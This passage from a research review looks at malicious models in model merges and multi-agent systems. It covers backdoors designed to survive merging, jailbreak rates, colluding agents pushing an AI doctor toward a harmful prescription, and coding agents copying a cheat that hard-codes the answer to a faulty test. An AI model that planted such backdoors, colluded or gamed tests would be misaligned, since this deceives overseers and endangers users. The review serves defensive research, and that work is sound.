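| MMLU-redux | 0.622 | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.687 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.620 | 0.668 |
| HumanEval | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| DS-1000 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.815 |
| IFBench | 0.140 | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.212 | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| IFEval | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.352 | 0.574 | 0.312 | 0.576 |

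On average, the malicious models did not harm greedy soup. Its total score was almost the same with the fine-tuned model in the pool and 1.5% higher with the inverted-reward model. Ten of the 20 scores match the honest score to three decimal places. Because the models sample their answers with some randomness, these matches probably mean that greedy soup excluded the malicious model and the software ran the same merged model with the same random seed. Of the other ten scores, five rose and five fell, with a largest drop of 1.4 percentage points. Greedy soup may have included the malicious model in some of those cases.

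The soup may not have worked as described, though. It starts with the best model and accepts only improvements, so it should do about as well as that model or better. Yet on IFEval the honest soup scored 0.278, while a router choosing among the same five models scored 0.568. The inverted-reward model scored 0.608 alone and should have become the starting point, but the soup scored only 0.352 with it in the pool. IFEval has few validation questions, so the ranking is noisy, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

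Yang and colleagues report a maximum drop of 8.10% for DARE-TIES. In the table, the total score falls by 4.7% with the inverted-reward model and 2.3% with the fine-tuned models. The 4.7% drop comes from the collapse on NLGraph mentioned earlier. Without that test, the total would have risen by 1.5%. The merged model did worse on NLGraph than the malicious model did alone (0.288), so its performance can't just be a blend of the models it was merged from. The merge may have damaged a more basic ability, such as answering in the required format. Reading the saved answers would show whether it did.

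Merging in a fine-tuned malicious model lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 0.574 to 0.312, close to the 0.274 that the malicious model scored alone. If the six merged models had contributed equally, the score would have been about 0.52. A different fine-tuned malicious model scored 0.060 alone on CocoNot but lowered the merged score by less than one percentage point. The sign vote might explain this difference if fine-tuning had changed the weights of the instruction-following model more, but the paper doesn't report the sizes of the changes, so this is a guess.

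### Why an ordinary backdoor disappears

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors, which *Among Us* did not. The researchers merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned for a different task: detecting paraphrases, checking whether a sentence answers a question, and spotting hate speech. One version had a standard backdoor that made it output a fixed word whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor worked 100% of the time before merging and 0% afterwards, with all four merging methods tested. The merged model could still detect paraphrases, but less accurately than a merge of clean models (68% against 78% with task arithmetic).

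The small merging coefficient seems to be the main reason the backdoor became less effective. A backdoor succeeds when the harmful output becomes more probable than the normal one, and a third of the original weight change may not be enough to achieve that. The honest models probably didn't cancel the backdoor, because different task vectors in the *RogueMerge* experiments were almost at right angles (their cosine distances were between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 is a right angle) and so mostly neither reinforced nor opposed one another.

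Longer outputs are more fragile, because the model has to get every token right. If each token of a harmful answer has probability p, an answer of L tokens appears with probability

p^L

If a model produces each token of a 20-token answer with probability 0.99, the full answer appears 82% of the time. If merging lowers that probability to 0.8, the full answer appears about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give this build-up of small errors as one reason why older attacks, most of them developed for image classifiers, fail on language models.

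*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) shows how dilution depends on the number of models. Its backdoor worked 91.67% of the time when the weights of two models were averaged, more than 87.5% of the time with three, and never with seven. The researchers did not try to strengthen the backdoor for small coefficients, but they mention this as a possible next step for an attacker.

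### Models designed to survive merging

Before these attacks appeared, researchers were already concerned that one model could dominate a merge. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues published a study of safety in popular merging methods, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. According to Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, the study found that a single misaligned model could make a merged model more toxic and easier to talk into harmful answers, while barely changing its scores on ordinary tasks. Later researchers studied what an attacker could do deliberately.

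An attacker doesn't control the coefficients or the choice of other models, and may not need to. Someone who trains a model to misbehave by itself gets a fixed harmful vector that works at a coefficient of one with nothing else added. Nothing guarantees that it will work at 0.3 with other task vectors mixed in. A model prepared for merging meets a stricter condition. The harmful behaviour has to appear at

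θ₀ + cΔ + ε

for every coefficient c in a plausible range and every moderate disturbance ε from the other models. Dilution then moves the merged model from one point where the attack works to another where it also works. Such points exist because a large model has billions of weights, and many different changes to them produce the same behaviour, some much less delicate than others.

A cruder way to make a harmful change survive merging is to make it larger. Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM, an earlier attack that does this, at two strengths. It almost never survived merging at the lower strength and always did at the higher one. But at the higher strength, the malicious model scored zero before merging on the task it was supposed to be good at, so anyone who tried it would have rejected it.

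Their own attack avoided that problem. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded 92–100% of the time after merging, depending on the method and the task. The merged model's accuracy at detecting paraphrases was about three points lower than in a clean merge, and its accuracy on the other two tasks was within about a point. The attack succeeded every time when the researchers merged six models, and it still worked after a merge with a published maths model from NVIDIA.

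Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found that some backdoors also resist dilution because their triggers exploit a weakness already in the base model. They merged one backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with nine clean versions, each with a coefficient of 0.1. A backdoor triggered by an arbitrary visual pattern then succeeded only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, while one whose trigger exploited an existing weakness succeeded 27% of the time on one set of images and 84% on another. Combining several attacks of this second kind into one raised these figures to 97% and nearly 100%.

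All ten models inherit the base model's weaknesses, so adding clean models doesn't dilute those weaknesses. Triggers that exploit them worked even on merges made entirely of clean models, so removing the malicious model would solve only part of the problem. Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of large language models.

*RogueMerge*, from June 2026, provides the strongest evidence for language models. Zhang and colleagues merged four fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them malicious. For tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), they added a fifth model trained for safety. The table gives average success rates over four merging methods. Familiar prompts resemble those the attacker prepared for, and new prompts are of a different kind.

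| Malicious model in the merge | Backdoor, familiar prompts | Backdoor, new prompts | Jailbreak, familiar prompts | Jailbreak, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40% |
| LoBAM | 23% | 52% | 19% | 54% |
| *RogueMerge* | 100% | 99% | 77% | 68% |

The paper's headline figures are a rise in success rate from 20% to 100% for backdoors and from 20% to 80% for jailbreaks. The 20% baselines come from the best earlier attack on familiar prompts, rather than from a merge without an attack. On new prompts, the best earlier attack already worked more than half the time, so *RogueMerge* improved on it less. The comparison that matters to an operator is with a merge without an attack. There, the backdoor never worked, whereas with *RogueMerge* it almost always did. Jailbreaks became far more successful on familiar prompts and about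 two and a half times as successful on new ones.

More elaborate merging methods didn't reliably weaken the attack. The researchers tried six methods in all. With TIES, the jailbreak rate on familiar prompts was 92%, compared with 76% for plain task arithmetic. DELLA, which drops entries at random but is more likely to keep large ones, had the lowest rate, at 54%. The backdoor still worked 84% of the time when the attacker guessed the wrong base model and the benign models came from a further-trained version of Llama-3.

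In the same comparison, the *Merge Hijacking* backdoor never worked after merging, although Yuan and colleagues had reported a success rate of at least 92% on the same base model. Both results could be right, since surviving one kind of merge doesn't guarantee surviving another. Yuan and colleagues' backdoor only had to produce a single word, in models lightly trained on short classification tasks. Zhang and colleagues required a whole web address from models each trained on 20,000 examples in areas such as maths and medicine. The address has more tokens to get wrong, and the heavier training may have caused more interference. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt a rival method to their setting, which often puts the rival at a disadvantage.

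### Why the results differ

In both *RogueMerge* and *Among Us*, malicious models that nobody had prepared for merging did little harm on some tests. In *RogueMerge*, ordinary fine-tuning raised the jailbreak rate on familiar prompts only from 2% to 3%, and in *Among Us*, the malicious models barely lowered DARE-TIES's score on CocoNot. But on new prompts in *RogueMerge*, which included elaborate jailbreaks written by users, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate from 27% to 40%. If CocoNot's requests are mostly plain ones, *Among Us* could have missed some loss of safety even from its own malicious models.

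Greedy soup's good results are also less reassuring than they look. The soup rejects a model only if adding it fails to raise the validation score. Suppose the current soup scores 0.60 and adding a backdoored model with a useful skill raises this to 0.62. The soup keeps the model, because the validation questions don't contain the trigger and so the backdoor doesn't lower the score. *RogueMerge*'s malicious models might even have an advantage in this test. With task arithmetic, a clean merge reached 123% of the base model's average score, while a merge with the backdoored model reached 132%. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested greedy soup, but nothing in the procedure seems likely to stop such a model.

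Merging many models may still dilute an attack. A plain average of six models gives each a coefficient of about 0.17, below the range of 0.25 to 0.4 in which Zhang and colleagues tested their attack. Their attack weakened towards the bottom of that range, and its jailbreaking success rate fell from 88% to 64% as they increased the number of merged tasks to five. But Yuan and colleagues' backdoor still worked well at 0.2, and the strongest attacks on image models worked at 0.1, so an attacker who expected the model to be averaged with many others could probably prepare for it. The safest reading of *Among Us* is that merging is robust to an attacker who doesn't know the model will be merged.

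### Defences and what they cost

Screening the submitted weights can miss some attacks, so most defences change how the models are merged or repair the merged model. Operators should also run safety tests on the merged model, because testing its components may not be enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack in which the components appear safe but merging them undermines the safeguards, without any trigger.

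One simple defence is norm clipping, which shrinks any task vector longer than a set limit. Zhang and colleagues tested three limits against their own attack. Capability is the merged model's average score as a percentage of the base model's.

| Limit | Backdoor success | Capability | Jailbreak success | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 132% | 70% | 128% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130% | 47% | 117% |
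| 1.0 | 41% | 123% | 40% | 115% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112% | 30% | 114% |

They call the loss of capability prohibitive, which seems too strong for the backdoor. Part of what is lost is capability that the malicious model had added. A clean merge scores 123%. Compared with that, the middle clipping limit loses nothing and the strictest loses 11 points, which still leaves the merged model better than the base model. An operator worried about backdoors might accept that loss. Clipping works less well against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 30% of the time at the strictest limit, about twice the rate for a clean merge.

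Safety-aware merging tries to keep a merge from weakening safeguards. SafeMERGE, which Roy and colleagues describe, needs a model that the operator trusts to be safe. In each layer, it compares the task model's change with the safe model's change using

cos(Δ_task, Δ_safe)

and keeps the task model's change if the two point in similar enough directions. Otherwise it uses the safe model's change for that layer.

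Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, adds two penalties to the merge. The first discourages movement in the directions that most affect responses to safety prompts. The second applies only if an overall alignment score A falls below a minimum:

[max(0, A_min − A)]²

The alignment score measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. If the base model scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95% of that, or 0.855, a merged model that scores 0.87 gets no penalty and one that scores 0.84 gets a small one.

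On Llama-3-8B, plain averaging produced a model with a toxicity rate of 22.7%. SafeMERGE lowered this to 11.8% and AlignMerge to 8.3%, compared with 6.1% for the safety-trained model alone. Capability fell slightly relative to the best specialist model, by 0.5 points with plain averaging, 1.6 with SafeMERGE and 0.1 with AlignMerge. The ranking was the same on average across four other model families. These figures may not capture refusals of harmless requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* found that existing merging methods dealt poorly with the conflict between refusing too little and refusing too much.

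Roy and colleagues aimed to prevent accidental loss of safety and did not include a malicious model. Both methods might help against a model that is always unsafe. They are less likely to stop a backdoor, because the attacker can leave the model's normal refusals intact.

Another approach is to subtract the unwanted behaviour. Song and Zheng point out that this requires a model that isolates the behaviour, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. As a substitute, Pawlak and colleagues planted their own backdoor with a white square as the trigger, calculated its vector, and subtracted that vector from the merged model. This lowered one attack's success rate from 84% to 67% and reduced accuracy by less than half a point, but the success rate of their strongest attack on the same images stayed above 99%.

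Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, got much better results by merging in one more model, trained to counteract backdoors. If Δ_m is the merged task vector and Δ_a is the extra model's, the repaired model is

θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_m + αΔ_a

where α sets the strength of the repair. Their method relies on an approximate regularity in models fine-tuned from the same base, which is that blending two models' weights also blends their features, the internal representations that each layer computes. The defender can therefore look for backdoor-like features in the merged model and train the extra model to suppress them while preserving the features of ordinary images. This takes a set of ordinary images but no knowledge of the trigger.

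In a merge of six image-classification models, the repair lowered the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5% and average accuracy from 63.6% to 58.7%. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and 9.8 on traffic signs, but by three points or less on the other four tasks. In the same test, subtracting a substitute backdoor, as Pawlak and colleagues had done, left the attack working 64% of the time and lowered average accuracy to 42.9%. When Zhu and colleagues redesigned the attack to get around their defence, it succeeded only 2.4% of the time. These results are for image models, and a backdoor in a language model may be harder to isolate because the model's output can be a long text instead of a single label.

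Defences applied while the merged model is running leave its weights unchanged, but they have other drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues had a second language model paraphrase every input, which often removed the trigger. This cut attack success from 100% to about 40% and lowered accuracy by less than two points, but every request needed the second model. They also tried CLEANGEN, which replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model. It completely stopped the backdoor that made the model produce a fixed word, but lowered accuracy at detecting hate speech from 85% to 57%. The backdoor that reversed the model's answer still worked about 70% of the time.

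## How the number and coordination of malicious models change the outcome

Most of the experiments so far put a single malicious model among several honest ones. An attacker who can get one model into a pool can often get in more, and those models can support one another. The added harm depends on how the system uses the models' answers, and it is easiest to calculate for a majority vote.

### What a vote can absorb

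Suppose five models answer a question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

If a malicious model replaces one of the honest models and always votes for the same wrong answer as any honest model that errs, the group is right only when at least three of the four remaining honest models are right. This happens 65% of the time, so the group does worse than one honest model working alone. With two malicious models, all three honest ones must be right, which happens 34% of the time. With three, the group is never right. If a single malicious model instead joins as a sixth voter, the right answer wins 53% of the time and ties 31% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss makes the group right 68% of the time, still slightly worse than a single honest model.

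A bigger group helps only if the malicious share stays small. Let φ be that share and p the accuracy of each honest model. In a very large group, the majority is almost always right if (1 − φ)p is more than one half, which means

φ < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is about 29% for p = 0.7 and 44% for p = 0.9. Above the limit, adding models in the same proportions makes the group more likely to be wrong.

These figures apply when all the wrong votes agree. If a question has many possible wrong answers, the wrong votes might all differ, and then two right votes are enough to win. The table compares these two extremes for a group of five, counting ties as failures.

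| Malicious models | Right, if all wrong votes agree | Right, if all wrong votes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 97% |
| 1 | 65% | 92% |
| 2 | 34% | 78% |
| 3 | 0% | 49% |

Two malicious models that agree on a wrong answer can keep the right one from winning outright, even if the honest models' mistakes don't match. If only two honest models are right, the vote is tied, so the right answer wins outright only when all three honest models give it, which again happens 34% of the time.

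Real models also don't err independently. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), which discusses networks of medical agents, points out that agents with similar architectures may hallucinate together, although most methods for tolerating bad participants assume independent errors. If five honest models were always right or wrong together, their vote would be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single model. Making one or two of the five malicious wouldn't lower that figure, because the remaining honest models would always outvote them. Much of the damage a malicious voter does is therefore to reduce the accuracy gained by combining independent models.

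### More malicious models in *Among Us*

Yang and colleagues tested larger numbers of malicious models in two systems, the graph-based router and debate. With five malicious models in the pool, scores fell by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on TruthfulQA, relative to the honest pool. The table compares these figures with the most damage any single malicious model did to each system in the main experiments.

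| Test | Worst single model, router | Worst single model, debate | Five malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 73% | 33% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 6% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 34% | 22% | 51.5% |

It is unclear whether the last column averages the two systems. If it does, debate must have lost at least 76% of its CocoNot score, because the router can't have lost more than 100%. The extra malicious models would then have done far more harm to debate than a single one did. The router's scores had less room to fall, since one steered model had already lowered its GSM8K score by more than the figure given for five. The earlier doubts about how the study scored CocoNot apply here too.

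The researchers also kept the pool size fixed and varied how similar the malicious models were. Scores generally fell as the malicious models became more alike, most clearly on CocoNot. This follows from the vote example, though Yang and colleagues call it counterintuitive. If two malicious models in a group of five back the same wrong answer, the group is right 34% of the time, but if they back different wrong answers, it may be right 78% of the time. Malicious models can back the same wrong answer without coordinating, because similar training can lead them to the same mistake.

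Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the router showed the same general pattern and it consults only one model per question. The researchers say they varied the diversity of malicious tasks, which suggests that the mixed pools contained models trained on bad answers in different subjects. A uniform pool might then hold more models trained to fail at the subject of the test, and those did more harm than the others in the study's earlier comparison. Separating the two explanations would require comparing malicious models that are equally bad at the same subject but give either matching or different wrong answers.

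### Why agreement takes 3f + 1 participants

Computer scientists worked out how many liars a group can tolerate long before language models existed. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. This is where the term Byzantine agent comes from. They reduced the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, with two requirements:

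- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that when messages are unsigned, a group can guarantee agreement among its loyal members despite f traitors only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one traitor takes four generals, and tolerating two takes seven.

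Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree if one of the three is a traitor, but four can. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has to obey the commander and attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before, so he must still attack. By the same reasoning, the second must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can collect three reports of the order and follow the majority, and a single traitor can no longer divide them.

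The limit depends on traitors being able to tell different generals different things. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. In many debates between language models, the software avoids the problem by copying the same text to every participant. Honest models would then agree if they all applied the same fixed rule to those messages.

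Honest models might still agree on a wrong answer. Take seven models, two of them malicious, with each honest model right 70% of the time. Seven is 3 × 2 + 1, so the honest models can be sure of agreeing. But if all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the majority is right only 53% of the time, compared with 87% for seven honest models. Lamport and colleagues deliberately left "a bad plan" undefined. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That may be true of a decision to attack or retreat, but not of a maths problem, where half of an evenly divided group is wrong.

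### Six bad agents in seven, or one in nine?

Experiments with language models seem to contradict both the theory and one another. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents kept working with six Byzantine members, far beyond the classical limit of two. On ten grade-school maths problems, the groups answered correctly 70% to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could communicate.

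The honest agent in this study was GPT-4o-mini, and the six "Byzantine" agents were copies of an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same ordinary instructions. The six were not trying to deceive anyone, so in the terms used here they were faulty, and only mildly so on the maths problems. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of the seven agents' answers to these problems were correct, so even if GPT-4o-mini got every one right, the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time. On ten questions about requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, the weak agents did much worse, and the group's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%.

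Zheng and colleagues then developed a method that weights agents by confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The system then chooses the answer r with the highest average confidence,

(1/|Aᵣ|) Σ Cᵢ

where Aᵣ is the set of agents that support r and Cᵢ is the confidence of agent i. The number of supporters matters only as a tie-breaker. In one version the agents state their own confidence, and in the other a small classifier, or probe, estimates it from the model's internal activations.

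The version with the probe chose the right answer every time on both sets of questions, again with six bad agents out of seven. But the researchers had picked questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and the initial accuracy of exactly one in seven suggests that the honest agent was always right and the other six always wrong. They had also trained the probe on examples of right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that a detector trained this way can find the one correct answer among seven, at least on twenty chosen questions. To use the probe, an operator needs the internal activations of every model, including the malicious ones.

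Self-reported confidence is easy to exploit. If five honest agents support the right answer with an average confidence of 0.9 and one malicious agent claims 1.0 for a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems from HMMT, a difficult maths competition. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem before they communicated. Three malicious agents then sent wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0, and under the confidence-weighted method the majority of the honest agents ended up right on only 10% of the problems.

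At the other extreme, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that one Byzantine agent among nine was enough to make consensus collapse. Their task has no right answer. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and for up to 50 rounds the agents propose numbers, give reasons and vote on whether to stop. The game ends early if two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. The honest agents succeed if they all settle on a number that one of them started with.

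Even without an adversary, small Qwen models reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Merely mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added real Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, nearly all failures were timeouts. The honest agents rarely stopped with different numbers or settled on a number that none of them had started with.

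One Byzantine agent couldn't have blocked the vote, because stopping required six of nine votes and eight of the voters were honest. The honest agents must have failed to converge or declined to stop. Their instructions may have contributed, because under one rule all agents had to propose the same number to win, so a single stubborn participant could prevent a win forever. Elsewhere, the instructions required only the honest agents to agree. The study tested only one attack strategy, with 25 runs per setting.

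These results conflict less than they seem to. The 3f + 1 theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents told to discuss a number until they agree are not following such a procedure. The theorem also covers the worst possible attack, so a group can survive more bad members than the limit if those members are merely weak. Finally, an honest agent can often recognise the right answer to a maths problem. Lamport's generals had no such check, and a game about arbitrary numbers has no right answer to recognise.

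### Adding classical filters

Two studies from 2026 gave language models part of the classical procedure. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, June 2026) used a similar number game with 15 honest agents, all running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some Byzantine agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones, since the total of 22 equals 3 × 7 + 1. Without this help, the honest agents often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten trials, they agreed seven times with no adversary but only once with two.

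If there may be f Byzantine agents, the filter removes the f highest and f lowest proposals before an honest agent reads them. It raised the rate of agreement to about 100% and kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the theorem allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their adversaries always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. An adversary that proposed numbers inside the honest agents' range could get past it.

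Part of the improvement has nothing to do with adversaries. With no Byzantine agents in the group, setting the filter to remove six proposals from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Removing twelve proposals from a group of fifteen leaves only a few in the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about. The filter is therefore a good way to reach agreement, but this result doesn't show whether a group would agree on the right answer to a question that has one.

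Written answers also have no highest and lowest values to trim. Lee and colleagues solved this in May by having each agent score its own answer and every answer it receives from 0 to 1. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. A malicious agent's claimed confidence no longer matters, because the receiving agent does the scoring.

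With this filter, the majority of the GPT-5.6-sol agents was right on 93.3% of the HMMT problems, compared with 10% under the confidence-weighted method. Three of the seven agents were malicious, one more than the classical limit. But the honest agents had all been right before they communicated, so a vote among them at that point would have scored 100%. Communication could only lower their accuracy, and the filter prevented most of that loss.

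Communication helped more when the honest agents had something to learn. In a group with four stronger Qwen models, two weaker ones and one malicious agent, the filter raised the weaker models' accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42–44% to 55–60%, and the stronger models' accuracy from 68% to 71–72%. Under the confidence-weighted method, the stronger models' accuracy fell to 47–55%.

The filter works only as well as the agents can judge answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Their malicious agents only repeated wrong answers from a weak model. A malicious agent that wrote a convincing false derivation, as in the debates described earlier, might well receive a high score.

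Filters that discard unusual answers can also discard honest ones. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not. Newer attacks also seem to get past existing filters. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider that lowered consensus from 46% to 14% and remained effective against earlier Byzantine defences, though training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed the effect.

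### Colluding advisers and a single decision-maker

In many systems, one model makes the decision after receiving input from several others, so malicious models have to influence its decision rather than win a vote. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested this with an "AI doctor" that answers questions about medication. Several malicious assistants recommended the same wrong drug, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. In one example, four of them recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure. The AI doctor's response acknowledged that the guidelines recommend lisinopril but prescribed hydroxyzine because the assistants agreed.

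The researchers tested three versions of the doctor on 50 questions with four colluding assistants, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. A doctor programmed to accept any consensus of more than three assistants gave a harmful answer every time. A doctor told to respect the majority and one left to reason for itself each gave a harmful answer 98% of the time. In a trial with a single question, two colluders failed to sway the first two doctors, but four or six succeeded.

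These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. The 100% result follows from the rule the researchers wrote into the program. The independent doctor's 98% may have little to do with collusion. The study counted any departure from the reference answer as harmful, including a different dose or frequency, and the researchers say this doctor often named the right drug with the wrong dose. They report no results without malicious assistants, so the doctor might have failed about as often with no advice. In the trial with one question, the independent doctor failed even with two colluders, while the doctor told to follow the majority did not, which is hard to explain if social pressure caused the failures.

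The result for the doctor told to respect the majority is the most informative. It suggests that such an instruction can override medical knowledge the model evidently has, although the size of the effect is uncertain without a baseline. Bashir and colleagues also conclude that coordinated advice is more dangerous than scattered wrong advice. The vote example makes this plausible, but all the assistants in their experiments were coordinated. A fairer test would compare four assistants recommending the same wrong drug with four each recommending a different wrong drug. A verifier that checked the final prescription removed every error, as expected, because the researchers had given it the correct answers.

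### When honest agents copy the cheating

All the calculations above treat the number of malicious models as fixed, but it grows while the system runs if honest models start to imitate a malicious one. In the vote among five models, the group's accuracy falls from 65% to 34% if one honest model starts to imitate the single malicious model that the attacker planted.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of imitation among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. The agents were ordinary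 released models, mostly gpt-5.6-luna.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings.

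Copying explains only part of this. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents in its network, so most of the initial 11% must have cheated for some other reason. Some may have cheated because they saw honest colleagues fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The gap between 44% and 2% may also partly reflect the problem itself, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its neighbours too. On the networks' second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 sessions.

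The controlled experiments give better evidence that exposure causes cheating. Vaid showed agents a shared record of their teammates' work and varied how many of the entries were cheats that the system had accepted.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat causes most of the harm, whereas in a vote among five members, the second malicious member causes more harm than the first. A single example can be enough because it shows agents a method that works and suggests that the system tolerates it. Vaid's results support both explanations. Showing lone agents a working cheat without attribution raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

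Susceptibility varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for every task or version. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so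 restarting agents between tasks seems to remove most of the effect.

Rejecting the bad work did not always keep later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would have stopped them.

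## Detecting and excluding malicious models

Most run-time defences try to identify the malicious model, then remove it, give it less weight or correct its output. An operator can see only a model's answers, its record and sometimes its internal activations. As Lee and colleagues note, honest agents cannot tell a faulty peer from a malicious one. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for auditing agents on a limited budget, counts any agent as malicious if it passes on corrupted information, intentionally or not. This is a sensible simplification while a system is running, because faulty and malicious models both spoil the answer.

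### Votes and supervisors in *Among Us*

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on their router, debate and feedback systems. The first kind uses no outside model. In the debate and feedback systems, the six models vote on which of them look suspicious, and the system excludes those and continues with the rest. Voting doesn't suit a router, because its models never read one another's answers. Instead, the language-model router picks at random between its two highest-ranked models, and the graph-based router uses its second choice when its confidence in the first is low.

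The second kind adds a supervisor model from outside the pool to score every model's first answer. The system then disables the lowest-scoring models before the collaboration starts. One supervisor was an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acting as a judge, and the other was the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper reports an average recovery rate of 95.31%, where the recovery rate is the defended system's score as a percentage of the honest pool's. Defences with a supervisor did 4.5 percentage points better than those without one. On CocoNot, the average recovery rate was 89.2% and the worst was about 75%. The paper's table of scores gives nearly the same averages if every score above the honest pool's counts as 100%. The table below uses that rule and adds the attacked systems without any defence. Each figure is an average over five tests and two malicious models.

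| System | No defence | Vote or second choice | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 83% | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| Graph-based router | 69% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Debate | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Feedback | 90% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The undefended systems averaged about 84% of their original scores, and the defences regained around 70% of the loss. The supervisors outperformed the models' own vote only with routers, while the vote did just as well in debate and feedback. Choosing at random between the two models a router ranked highest barely helped, and it lowered the HumanEval score from 0.836 to 0.721.

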